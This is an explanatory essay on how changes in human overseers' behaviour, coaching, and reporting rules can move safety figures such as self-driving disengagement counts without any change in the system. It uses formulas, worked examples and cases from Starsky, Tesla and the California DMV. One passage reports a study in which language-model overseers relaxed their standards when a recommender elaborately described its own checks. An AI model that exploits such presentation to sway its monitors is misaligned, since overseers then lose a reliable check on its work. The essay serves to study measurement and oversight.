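# Improving reported safety figures by changing how human overseers behave

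## How overseers' decisions enter a safety figure

Many automated systems have a human overseer, whose job is to watch, check, approve or correct what the system does. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, ready to take over. A content reviewer checks posts that a platform's software has sorted. An office worker may have to approve the steps of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An intervention is any act by which an overseer stops, corrects or refuses what the system does.

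Companies and regulators often judge the safety of a system with human overseers from the record of what those overseers did. This record is easy to collect because it builds up during normal work, and nobody has to check separately whether the system was right each time. But a safety figure based on this record, called an oversight figure, depends on both the system and its overseers. If the overseers' instructions, pay or workload change, the figure can improve even though the system has not changed.

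Overseers' behavior may change deliberately, as when a manager coaches them in order to lower a published count. It may also change without anyone planning it, as when shifts get longer and attention falls. Some guidance has good reasons behind it, since an unnecessary grab at the steering wheel can cause an accident. The figure can move in the same way in all of these cases, so its movement is not evidence of anyone's intent.

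### Three kinds of oversight figure

The simplest figure is a count of interventions, usually per mile or per task, and a lower count looks safer. The best-known example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing self-driving cars have told the state how often the driver or the system itself switched off self-driving mode.

An agreement score is the share of an overseer's decisions that match a second opinion, and a higher score looks better. The second opinion may come from an auditor, as with content reviewers' accuracy scores, or from the algorithm whose recommendations the overseer has to check.

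Review coverage is the share of a system's actions that a person approved. An AI agent that sends its user a permission prompt (a request for approval) before every action has 100% coverage, even if the user approves the prompts without reading them. High coverage therefore looks like human control even when the user isn't checking the actions.

### From overseers' decisions to the reported number

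The error rate *e* is the share of situations in which the system does the wrong thing. The hit rate *h* is the share of those errors on which the overseer intervenes. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct actions on which the overseer intervenes.

Every intervention is either a caught error or a false alarm. Caught errors make up a share *e·h* of all situations. Correct actions make up a share 1 − *e*, and the overseer interrupts a fraction *f* of them. The reported intervention rate *R* is the sum:

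R = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The overseer does nothing about the remaining errors, so the missed-error rate is:

e·(1 − h)

The second quantity matters more for safety but is much harder to observe. When an overseer does nothing, the log looks the same whether the system was right or wrong, unless a crash or a complaint reveals the error.

Suppose a system meets 10,000 situations and errs in 1% of them. Its overseer catches 90% of the errors and interrupts 0.5% of the correct actions. The overseer therefore intervenes about 140 times, for 90 errors and about 50 false alarms, and misses 10 errors. The organisation can lower the number of interventions either by coaching the overseer to intervene less or by improving the system until it errs half as often.

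| Scenario | e | h | f | Interventions | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 90% | 0.5% | about 140 | 10 |
| Overseer coached to intervene less | 1% | 60% | 0.1% | about 70 | 40 |
| System errs half as often | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% | about 95 | 5 |

Coaching halves the reported number of interventions and quadruples the missed errors. The real improvement halves the missed errors but lowers the intervention count by only a third. Ranking the two by interventions therefore favors the coached version.

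The reason is false alarms. Correct actions outnumber errors 99 to 1, so even a small *f* produces many interventions. Improving the system hardly changes the number of false alarms. A flawless system would still have 50 interventions per 10,000 situations under the original overseer, and any system would have none if the overseer never intervened.

A reader who sees the count fall from 140 to 70 and assumes that the overseer has not changed can solve the formula for *e* and get an error rate of about 0.22%, which would mean about 2 missed errors per 10,000 situations. In the coached scenario, the true number of missed errors is 40.

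Sorting interventions into necessary and unnecessary ones does not fix the problem and can make it worse. At first, 65% of interventions catch a real error. After coaching, the share rises to 86%, which an organisation could honestly present as better judgement by its drivers. After the real improvement, the share falls below half because there are fewer errors to catch and just as many false alarms.

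Agreement scores have a similar weakness. Suppose an auditor checks all 10,000 of the overseer's decisions and is always right. The overseer's wrong decisions are the missed errors plus the false alarms, which total about 60 at the starting point, 50 after coaching, and 55 after the real improvement. Coaching therefore raises the score from 99.4% to 99.5%, even though the overseer lets four times as many errors through. An overseer who approved everything without looking would still score 99%. If the second opinion comes from the system itself, the agreement score is 1 − *R*, so every intervention lowers it, including the ones that prevented harm.

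If a person reviews a randomly chosen share *k* of the system's actions, the missed-error rate becomes *e*·(1 − *k·h*). Review coverage measures only *k*. At a 1% error rate, a tired overseer who reviews all 10,000 actions and catches 30% of the errors misses 70 of them. An attentive overseer who reviews half the actions and catches 90% of the errors in that half leaves 55 undetected, so the second arrangement is safer despite having half the coverage.

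### Seeing less, or setting a higher bar

An overseer's hit rate can fall because they have become worse at telling errors from correct actions, or because they can tell them apart as well as before but are more reluctant to act. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception experiments, such as asking whether a listener had heard a faint tone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who monitor AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

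The theory assumes that each situation gives the overseer an impression of how wrong things look. Errors look worse than correct actions on average, but impressions vary enough that some correct manoeuvres look more alarming than some dangerous ones. The overseer intervenes when the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. The hit rate is the proportion of errors that lead to an intervention, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct actions that do.

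Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Write *z*(*h*) for the hit rate converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, and *z*(*f*) for the false-alarm rate converted in the same way. Then:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½·[z(h) + z(f)]

The first measure, *d′*, is sensitivity, the distance between the average error and the average correct action as they appear to the overseer. A *d′* of zero means the overseer cannot tell them apart. The second, *c*, is the position of the bar relative to the neutral point halfway between the two averages. A higher *c* means more reluctance to intervene. Raising the bar lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate requires greater sensitivity.

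Applied to the worked example, with the system's error rate fixed at 1%, the formulas give the following.

| What happens to the overseer | h | f | d′ | Interventions | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0.5% | 3.86 | about 140 | 10 |
| Higher bar, same sensitivity | 78% | 0.1% | 3.86 | about 88 | 22 |
| Lower sensitivity, same false-alarm rate | 60% | 0.5% | 2.83 | about 110 | 40 |
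| Coached overseer from the example | 60% | 0.1% | 3.34 | about 70 | 40 |
| Greater sensitivity, fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 4.37 | about 100 | 10 |

The intervention count falls in every row after the starting point. In the last row, it falls because the overseer has learned to recognise harmless situations while still catching as many errors as before, which is what good training should achieve. The coached overseer has a higher bar for intervening and somewhat lower sensitivity. With the higher bar alone, the overseer would have missed 22 errors instead of 40, but the intervention count would still have been lower than it was when the system's error rate was halved.

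The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory quality inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually this happens because their bar for calling an item faulty has moved, not because tiredness has made them less able to see faults. The remedies that work for a moved bar would fail if sensitivity were the cause. In another case they collect, the wording of a judge's instructions on reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Something similar happens when an employer rewrites the guidance for overseers.

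Sensitivity can fall for reasons outside the overseer's control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection. It lists badly designed interfaces, too little time to look, and evidence that is late, hidden or scattered across several systems. Lapses in attention, motivation and training can also lower sensitivity.

A high bar is not wrong in itself. The best position depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In its simplest form the rule compares two likelihoods. The overseer should intervene when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct action, where:

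β = [(1 − e) / e] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

At an error rate of 1%, the first factor is 99. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overseer should act only on very strong signs of trouble. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to 1, and the overseer should act as soon as the impression fits an error better than a correct action, even though the chance of an error is then still only 1%. When the system improves to an error rate of 0.5%, the first factor rises to 199, so the overseer has good reason to require stronger signs before stepping in. Some decline in *h* and *f* can therefore follow from a real improvement in the system.

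The same rule also works in reverse, to estimate the relative weight an overseer's behaviour gives to missed errors and false alarms. The original overseer acts as if a missed error were about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The coached overseer acts as if a missed error were slightly less bad than a false alarm. Few organisations would defend that weighting for a car in traffic, though it might be reasonable for a spam filter. These calculations assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that simple yes-or-no decisions cannot test this assumption, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the change.

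*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an overseer's standard for approval can shift while the work under review stays the same. The overseers were five language models, not people. Each judged recommendations, such as which restaurant met a customer's criteria, and half of the recommendations broke exactly one criterion. The overseers could always see the reviews that exposed the mistake. The researchers varied the presentation, including how elaborately the recommender described its own checks.

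In the version where the reviews had no restaurant labels, overseers who saw no such account rejected 99% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the right ones. With a detailed account, they rejected 100% and 60%. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 entirely because overseers set a lower bar for rejection. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, measured by *d′*, rose from 2.42 to 2.66. By the formula for *R*, the rejection rate rose from 69% to 80% on an identical set of recommendations. A manager who watched only that rate would have concluded that the recommending system had got worse.

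The shift went in the opposite direction from coaching and occurred mainly in three of the five models; two models from Anthropic barely changed. The experiment had no human participants, so it gives no estimate of how much people's criteria would shift. The measurement problem still applies to people, because the arithmetic is the same for any overseer. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations track the false-alarm rate and the criterion alongside accuracy. They also estimate that the stricter overseer is worth having only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

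### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The general problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy, where central banks had targeted measures of the money supply because those measures had tracked inflation well. Goodhart observed that a pattern of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as Takeda and Ueda quote the original paper. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described the remark as a humorous "throwaway line" based on limited observation. People who cite the law often leave out another point from that account, that authorities that have set a target also want to show success and may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result.

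For oversight figures, the pattern is the link between *R* and *e*. As long as overseers behave consistently, fewer interventions mean fewer errors, and the count is a fair guide. Once an organisation rewards a low count, *h* and *f* begin to change and the link weakens.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, goes further and holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's examples include police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some departments failed to record complaints until they had solved them, and some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to many other break-ins, probably including ones they had not committed. This distorted the administration of justice as well as the statistics.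 In the worked example, coaching likewise spoils the count as a measure and also leaves 30 more errors uncorrected.

Both laws give a reason to look for changes in overseers' behaviour wherever money or permission to operate depends on the figure. They are not precise predictions, and they don't establish whether such a change happened in a given case.

### Three questions about a changed figure

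Anyone who wants to interpret a rise or fall in an oversight figure can ask the following.

1. **Did the system's error rate change?** This calls for evidence about the system that does not pass through the overseer's decision to act. A new software version is a reason to expect a change but does not establish one. The error rate can also fall because the work got easier, for example when a company moves its test cars from a city centre to quiet suburbs.

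2. **Were missed errors measured?** Missed errors separate the coached overseer (40) from the improved system (5), where the intervention count points the wrong way. Measuring them requires a set of known errors, and the set has to be large enough. With 100 known errors, a measured hit rate of 90% has a margin of about six percentage points either way. That is ample to detect a fall to 60%, but too coarse to settle whether the rate slipped from 90% to 87%.

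3. **Did the organisation disclose changes in overseers' instructions or workload?** New guidance, a bonus scheme, longer shifts or a larger caseload can each move *h* and *f*. Disclosure tells outsiders that figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable, even when the change was sensible. Silence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an organisation can fail to notice that its overseers have drifted.

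## Telling safety drivers when to take over

For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies about their work. The drivers had an average of 6.8 years of professional driving experience. Their main duty was to judge in real time how risky the scene was and whether the car could handle it alone, and to take over before any danger arose. This means predicting what the car will do, because a driver who waits for proof of a mistake may take over too late.

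Sometimes the car alerts the safety driver to take over. Companies testing in California used to report how quickly their drivers responded to these alerts, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. However, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. In these cases the driver has to notice the problem as well as react to it, so the reaction time after an alert is a best case.

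Suppose a test car approaches a stopped van at 50 km/h. If the software has detected the van and brakes gently, it will start braking about 48 metres away. A driver who takes 0.85 seconds to react and then brakes hard can still stop in time if they start reacting at least 26 metres away. That leaves the driver about 1.6 seconds to decide whether the software is a little late or has failed to detect the van. A driver who starts reacting half a second too late hits the van at about 35 km/h. This assumes that the driver is watching the road, which the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was not.

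As the driver waits, it becomes clearer whether the car is going to brake, but there is less room to stop. Drivers who take over early will interrupt many cars that were about to brake anyway. Taking over late makes these interruptions rare but leaves no margin for surprises. A company's instructions help determine when in those 1.6 seconds its drivers act.

### Taking over only to prevent a crash

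Companies normally tell safety drivers to take over early. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, notes in 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. If drivers are instead told to take over only to prevent a crash, they ignore some errors, such as the car running a red light on an empty road, and wait until a crash looks likely before acting on the rest. Both changes lower the false-alarm rate and the hit rate.

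In the earlier worked example, the overseer caught 90 of the system's 100 errors and interrupted about 50 correct actions. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors would have led to a crash and the other 80 would have harmed nobody on that occasion. Under the new instruction, the driver lets the 80 harmless errors pass and makes only 10 unnecessary takeovers. The driver also catches 17 of the 20 dangerous errors instead of 18, because one takeover comes too late.

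| Instruction | Takeovers | Hit rate, all errors | Hit rate, dangerous errors | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over at any concern | about 140 | 90% | 90% | 2 |
| Take over only to prevent a crash | 27 | 17% | 85% | 3 |

The distance between takeovers is now about five times as long, although the software is the same and there is one more crash. A company that counted only the dangerous errors would see a hit rate of 85%, barely lower than before. But the 80 harmless errors also matter, because software that misreads a red light on an empty road may misread one at a busy junction, and the company no longer learns about these errors from the takeover record.

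*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake in disengagement data. Some takeovers are unnecessary because the driver lacks confidence in the car or finds the ride uncomfortable. Some dangerous situations go unrecorded because neither the car nor the driver recognises them and luck prevents any harm. If drivers are told to take over only to prevent a crash, dangerous situations that they recognise but let pass also go unrecorded. Zhao and colleagues conclude that treating the disengagement rate as a safety indicator is potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety.

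### Starsky Robotics

In an article on the technology site HackerNoon, Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, described how this happened in its own testing. Early in development, the company had a big status board that showed various measures of the system, most prominently miles per disengagement. Management made clear that this number mattered to investors, and the number improved.

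After a few weeks of improvement, the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. As a favour to the company, the safety driver had been leaving self-driving mode on through these problems as long as the truck didn't threaten other traffic. Starsky says it then rethought its entire approach to metrics and changed how it communicated with investors.

In this account, management said which number mattered, and the driver worked out that holding back would improve it. Nobody ordered the driver to do this, and the managers seem not to have intended it. The driver acted deliberately, but apparently to be helpful and not to deceive anyone.

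The driver's rule is understandable because a fault on an empty road usually harms nobody, but a truck that drifts in its lane on an empty highway could also drift beside a car. The figure on the board had come to depend on how often the truck's faults happened near other vehicles. If four out of five faults occurred on empty stretches and the driver stopped reacting to those, miles per disengagement would rise fivefold with no change to the truck.

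The engineers also lost information. Starsky's article recommends examining disengagements one by one to learn from them, and says that progress is impossible without them. If the driver lets a fault pass, the engineers have no disengagement to examine. In this case the board showed only improvement, and the company discovered the problem because an executive went out and watched the truck.

The article gives no mileage or dates, and Starsky wrote it to persuade readers that miles per disengagement means little without context, a claim the story supports. But Starsky was also admitting that its own testing had gone wrong, which it had little reason to invent. The story is good evidence that testing can go wrong in this way without an order, but it does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

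### Tesla's Project Rodeo

Tesla, by contrast, trained some of its test drivers to take over late. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises an October 2024 Business Insider account of Project Rodeo, a group of drivers who pushed the company's driver-assistance software to its limits on public roads. Business Insider interviewed nine current and former Project Rodeo drivers and three engineers who worked on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Most of them asked to remain anonymous.

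The project had several teams. Drivers in the "golden manual" team followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. Those in the "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and intervened only to prevent a collision. If they took over because a situation had become uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had done so too soon. Even drivers on other teams felt they had to let risky situations continue in order to keep their jobs.

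John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking. Nobody told him to break the law deliberately, but he said it was strongly implied. Another former tester recalled a car that lunged at a cyclist and came within about three feet before he stopped it. The trainer in the car called this late reaction "perfect". Such praise probably influences drivers at least as much as written guidance does. The safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed preferred to learn from practice and co-workers rather than from lessons.

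The engineers said they wanted data. If the driver takes over too early, they explained, nobody finds out what the software would have done next or why. An early takeover does leave it unclear whether the driver caught an error or interrupted a car that was about to correct itself. Waiting resolves the question but risks hitting someone who never agreed to take part in a test. Simulation can provide some of the same information more safely. In 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Templeton notes that more sophisticated teams rebuild the situation in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

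Project Rodeo is good evidence that guidance changes when drivers take over. Its drivers said they waited through situations in which they would otherwise have braked, which would have lowered any count of interventions on those drives.

The account is not evidence that Tesla was gaming a figure. Nobody in it said that the company wanted fewer interventions for a report, and the engineers gave a different reason. Templeton pointed out in 2022 that Tesla was missing from California's disengagement reports because it classed its Full Self-Driving software as driver assistance, which the rules exempted. During that time, late takeovers could not improve a figure in those reports. A company trying to produce a clean record would also have little reason to use a team that looks for dangerous situations.

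Less is known about Tesla's instructions since then. In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with nine former data labelers, who annotate video to train the software, and a former self-driving engineer. Two of them had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the software had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not report whether these drivers were testers or customers. They may have been following an instruction to wait, or the car may have surprised them.

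The former employees also described two large screens in Tesla's Utah office that showed miles between driver interventions. The screens resemble Starsky's status board, except that the labelers who worked in the office were not driving the cars. One of them said the number went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement, which successful coaching of drivers should have produced.

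Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely, and both could take control. Some cars still had a monitor in the front seat in 2026. Reuters did not describe when Tesla told these monitors to step in, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions, so it is unclear whether the company continued Project Rodeo's approach.

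### The disadvantage of having cautious drivers

In November 2020 Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on the blog Safe Autonomy that companies have an incentive to tell safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Developers are so secretive that outsiders have almost no measure of their progress except disengagement rates, which the media turn into a "horse race". A company's next round of funding may depend on how it does in that race. If it tells its drivers to be extra quick to take over, its rate gets worse and it appears to fall behind.

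Koopman was careful not to accuse companies of doing this intentionally. He worried that people under competitive pressure would let borderline cases go and convince themselves that this was probably safe enough. Conversely, a company that trained its drivers better might see its disengagement rate rise while its road testing became safer.

Koopman illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Late at night, a test car is about to run a red light. The company has told the driver to make sure the disengagement numbers look good. The driver sees no cross traffic and lets the car continue, so nobody gets hurt and the company has no disengagement to report.

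Koopman's case is hypothetical, but Starsky's driver also let errors pass when no traffic was in danger, and did so without the instruction Koopman imagined. Test vehicles do misread red lights. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed-traffic tests of a self-driving research van from the Technical University of Munich. On three occasions, the van's software classified a red light as green or off, and the driver took over.

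Apple's experience illustrates the disadvantage for a cautious company. After its high disengagement count attracted attention, The Loop's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019) quoted a letter from Jamie Waydo, a senior director of engineering at Apple, who wrote that the company required its drivers to take manual control whenever the system met "a scenario beyond our currently proven abilities". This policy was sensible for an immature system, which is likely to make many errors.

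It also made Apple's figure hard to interpret, because the total did not separate disengagements caused by caution from those caused by the limits of the software. Apple emphasised the caution, but the same letter said that the system was not yet designed to operate in all conditions.

Before Koopman objected, Brad Templeton (2019) had warned in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the metric was pushing companies towards things that might be unsafe. Neither writer named a company that had told its drivers to hold back from taking over to improve the figures it reported to the state. Starsky only partly supports the argument, because the pressure there came from what management said about investors, not from a public ranking.

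### Courtesy and excess caution

Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise and its chief technology officer at the time, had a different complaint about the same metric. In a January 2020 essay, covered in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he argued that many takeovers do not reflect a dangerous error by the car. He wrote that drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution about something the car could have handled, much as a passenger in the back seat may feel the urge to grab the wheel. GM Authority (2020) quoted the essay's claim that in a sufficiently complex environment, even a well-trained and attentive driver would find it nearly impossible to avoid touching the wheel.

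Vogt concluded that the public should not use disengagements to compare companies or to judge whether a car is ready for commercial use. He wanted a statistically sound comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers in the same environment instead. Cruise stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was testing in San Francisco, where disengagements are harder to avoid than on quiet roads.

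The claim about unnecessary takeovers is still plausible. Seegert and colleagues recorded 30 takeovers in 236 km of self-driving. An expert reviewed the data from each one and judged six (20%) unnecessary because the van had been driving safely and legally. In other cases, the van had misbehaved but would probably have recovered on its own. These figures come from a prototype on a single route, and the researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective, so the share at Cruise may have been quite different.

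A company can respond to unnecessary takeovers by leaving them out of the count afterwards or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. We can roughly compare the two using the Munich data if we assume that waiting would have prevented the six unnecessary takeovers and the three at red lights, where there was no immediate danger.

| Response | Takeovers counted | Kilometres per takeover | Red lights the van would have run |
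|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Leave unnecessary takeovers out of the count | 24 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Tell drivers to wait | 21 | 11.2 | 3 |

Vogt's argument supports changing the count. It does not support telling drivers to wait, even though that produces the best figure in the table.

Waiting would probably have had worse consequences than three red lights, because drivers cannot tell in advance which takeovers will turn out to be unnecessary. Five of the six unnecessary takeovers happened while the van was approaching an object it had detected. But in eight other cases the software lost track of an object that was still there, and once it accelerated towards a space occupied by a bus. These situations may look much the same to the driver at first. If waiting had prevented those five takeovers but caused one collision, it would have been worthwhile only if a collision were less than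 five times as bad as an unnecessary takeover. Seegert and colleagues attribute the unnecessary takeovers to a lack of trust in the van, but some distrust seems reasonable given how often it lost track of objects.

4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* describes courtesy takeovers, in which a car pauses or takes too long to turn and the driver intervenes to be nice to the people waiting, with no safety risk. The driver could often wait a bit longer, and the engineers would find out whether the car could resolve the situation on its own. Vogt's point does give some support to later takeovers in these cases, though other road users would have to wait longer.

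Changing which takeovers are counted can hide dangerous driving. Koopman also imagined a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation predicts a collision. If the car would have missed a pedestrian by one inch, the company could leave that takeover out, although the car had clearly done something dangerous. Templeton proposed sorting takeovers by what a simulation predicts, with a separate category for concerns that turned out to be misplaced, but doubted that all companies would measure them the same way without audits.

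A company that wants fewer unnecessary takeovers can also help its drivers recognise what the car can handle. Seegert and colleagues suggest giving drivers better information about the system's confidence. That should help when the software reports low confidence in what it has detected, but it may not when the software has lost track of a bus and reports high confidence that the road is clear.

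## Which takeovers are counted and who is blamed

After a safety driver takes over, the company decides whether to include the takeover in its public report and what cause to give. Either decision can change the published figure without any change in the car or the driver. Until 2026, companies testing in California made these decisions under a reporting rule of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

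### From the driver's log to the public report

The rule was section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. Under this rule, leaving self-driving mode counted as a disengagement only if there was a detected fault in the self-driving technology or if the test driver had to take over at once to keep the car safe. Each year, every company reported its self-driving miles and, for each disengagement, who had initiated it, the type of road, and a plain-language description of the cause.

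Suppose a test car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting. The car has not started to slow down, so the driver brakes, which switches off self-driving mode. The log shows the time, the car's speed and the driver's foot on the brake, but not whether the car was about to brake anyway.

The company's staff now have to decide whether safe operation required the takeover. They can trust the driver's judgement or replay the scene in a simulator. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, disregarded takeovers if its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024). This US Department of Transportation study also found that drivers initiated 86% of disengagements, and it notes that each company had its own definition of a reportable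 takeover.

If the staff decide to report the takeover, they name the test driver as the initiator, because the driver braked. They describe the cause in their own words, since the DMV gave them no list of causes. They could write that the software failed to detect the pedestrian, that the pedestrian seemed about to step out, or that the driver was being careful.

In the earlier worked example, the driver took over about 140 times and caught 90 errors, 18 of which would have led to a crash. The company could publish any of these three counts for the same drives.

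| Takeovers the company reports | Published count | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | about 140 | 10 |
| Those where the car had made an error | 90 | 10 |
| Those that prevented a crash, according to a perfect simulation | 18 | 10 |

The highest count is almost eight times the lowest. Leaving takeovers out of the report can make the car look ready for a next step, such as driving without a safety driver, when it isn't. Unlike coaching drivers to wait, it does not make the test drives themselves more dangerous.

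### What the old rule required

When the California DMV abolished the reports in 2026, it described the old rule differently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* states that section 227.50 had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

This does not match the text of the regulation, which determined what companies had to report. A company could leave out cases where a driver switched off self-driving mode at the end of a route, because the driver was not responding to a failure or a danger. A precautionary takeover counted only if safe operation required it, and the rule did not explain how to judge whether it did. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, which used the reports to argue that the cars still needed drivers, also described the definition as narrow.

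The DMV may have been thinking of what companies reported. Khan and colleagues note that in many of the 2022 and 2023 cases, drivers took over out of caution because they had been told to do so if they had any doubts. Companies therefore commonly reported precautionary takeovers, even though the rule did not clearly require them to.

Another likely explanation is that the DMV had proposed a wider rule and then dropped it. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, still contains the proposal's wording. The proposed rule would have covered any deactivation that the test driver "determines" to be "appropriate", whatever a simulation predicted. The only exceptions were expected disengagements in a planned test or at the edge of the area where the car could operate. The DMV's description of the old rule fits this proposal much better than section 227.50.

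If companies had reported every takeover, the old reports would have included many harmless ones, but all companies would have counted the same things. Under the actual rule, a company might have had a high count simply because it excluded fewer takeovers.

### Google's routine takeovers

Google's report for 2016 listed 124 disengagements in about 636,000 miles of self-driving. The company said its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of these switches routine. It also said its drivers took over in many situations where safety did not require it.

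The old definition allowed Google to leave these takeovers out, and Google disclosed that it had done so, so the report is not evidence of concealment. But readers could not check how Google had sorted the takeovers, and there were so many that missorting even a small share would have greatly changed the result.

Suppose there were 5,000 takeovers in total, a number chosen only for illustration. If Google had wrongly classed just 1% of the 4,876 unreported ones as routine, the report would have omitted about 49 disengagements. The correct count would have been 173, which is 40% higher than the reported 124, and the average distance between disengagements would have fallen from about 5,100 miles to 3,700.

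### Who took over and why

Khan and colleagues analysed 14,778 disengagements from 2022 and 2023, of which drivers initiated 86%. That figure includes drivers who prevented a crash and drivers who interrupted a car that was driving correctly, so it does not measure how often the driver or the software was at fault.

The descriptions were too repetitive to help much in telling these apart. In 2022, companies used 238 different descriptions for 8,216 disengagements. In 2023, they used 304 for 6,562, and almost half of those came from one new entrant, Bosch. Across both years, each description covered about 27 disengagements on average, so it could include little about any particular one.

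Earlier reports were even less informative. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of the 159,840 disengagements that companies reported from September 2014 to November 2018. The study's researchers excluded about 147,000 of these, from two companies, because the companies had described every takeover by a person as "operator takeover", which doesn't explain why the person took over.

The industry's total also depended heavily on Apple, which had a policy of cautious takeovers. Apple submitted about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The total fell by 20% between the two years because Apple's count fell by almost half, while the combined count of all other companies rose by about 50%. These changes don't show whether the cars got safer, because mileage, software and drivers' behaviour may all have changed too.

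The reported causes varied just as much. Khan and colleagues classified 30% of disengagements in 2022 as planning problems, where the software chose a bad path or manoeuvre, and 9% in 2023. They attribute such shifts partly to companies joining or leaving the programme and changes in how companies described the facts, and partly to software updates and different driving conditions.

Each year, companies attributed less than 2% of disengagements to factors outside the car, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre. Only two descriptions mentioned a mistake by the safety driver, who in both cases had switched off self-driving mode by accident. This is unsurprising, because the most serious mistake, failing to take over, produces no disengagement to report.

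### The red light in San Francisco

In December 2016, one of Uber's self-driving test cars ran a red light in San Francisco, and a taxi's dashboard camera recorded it. Uber attributed the incident to human error and suspended the driver. In February 2017 the New York Times, citing internal Uber documents and two employees, reported that the car had been driving itself. According to the documents, Uber's mapping software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area.

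The driver may still have made a mistake, since a safety driver should stop a car that is about to run a red light. But in that case both the software and the driver failed to stop the car, and Uber mentioned only the driver in its explanation.

Blaming the driver makes the software look better than it is and leads to the wrong remedy. Suspending one driver does not fix software that cannot recognise a traffic light, so the next driver will face the same problem. The documents contradict Uber's public account, but they do not establish whether the people who gave it knew then that the car had been driving itself.

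The incident would not have appeared in a disengagement report anyway. Uber was testing without a California permit, which it argued it did not need because a person was monitoring the car. Even with a permit, Uber would have had no disengagement to report if the driver never took over.

### California's 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it had adopted new regulations. The regulations end disengagement reports and introduce three new monthly reports.

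| New report | Type of testing | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | With a safety driver | The driver takes over in response to a system failure |
| Immobilisations | Without a driver | The car gets stuck and a person has to drive it, on site or remotely |
| Hard braking | Both | In self-driving mode, the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |

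The final text in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction in the self-driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that keeps the self-driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

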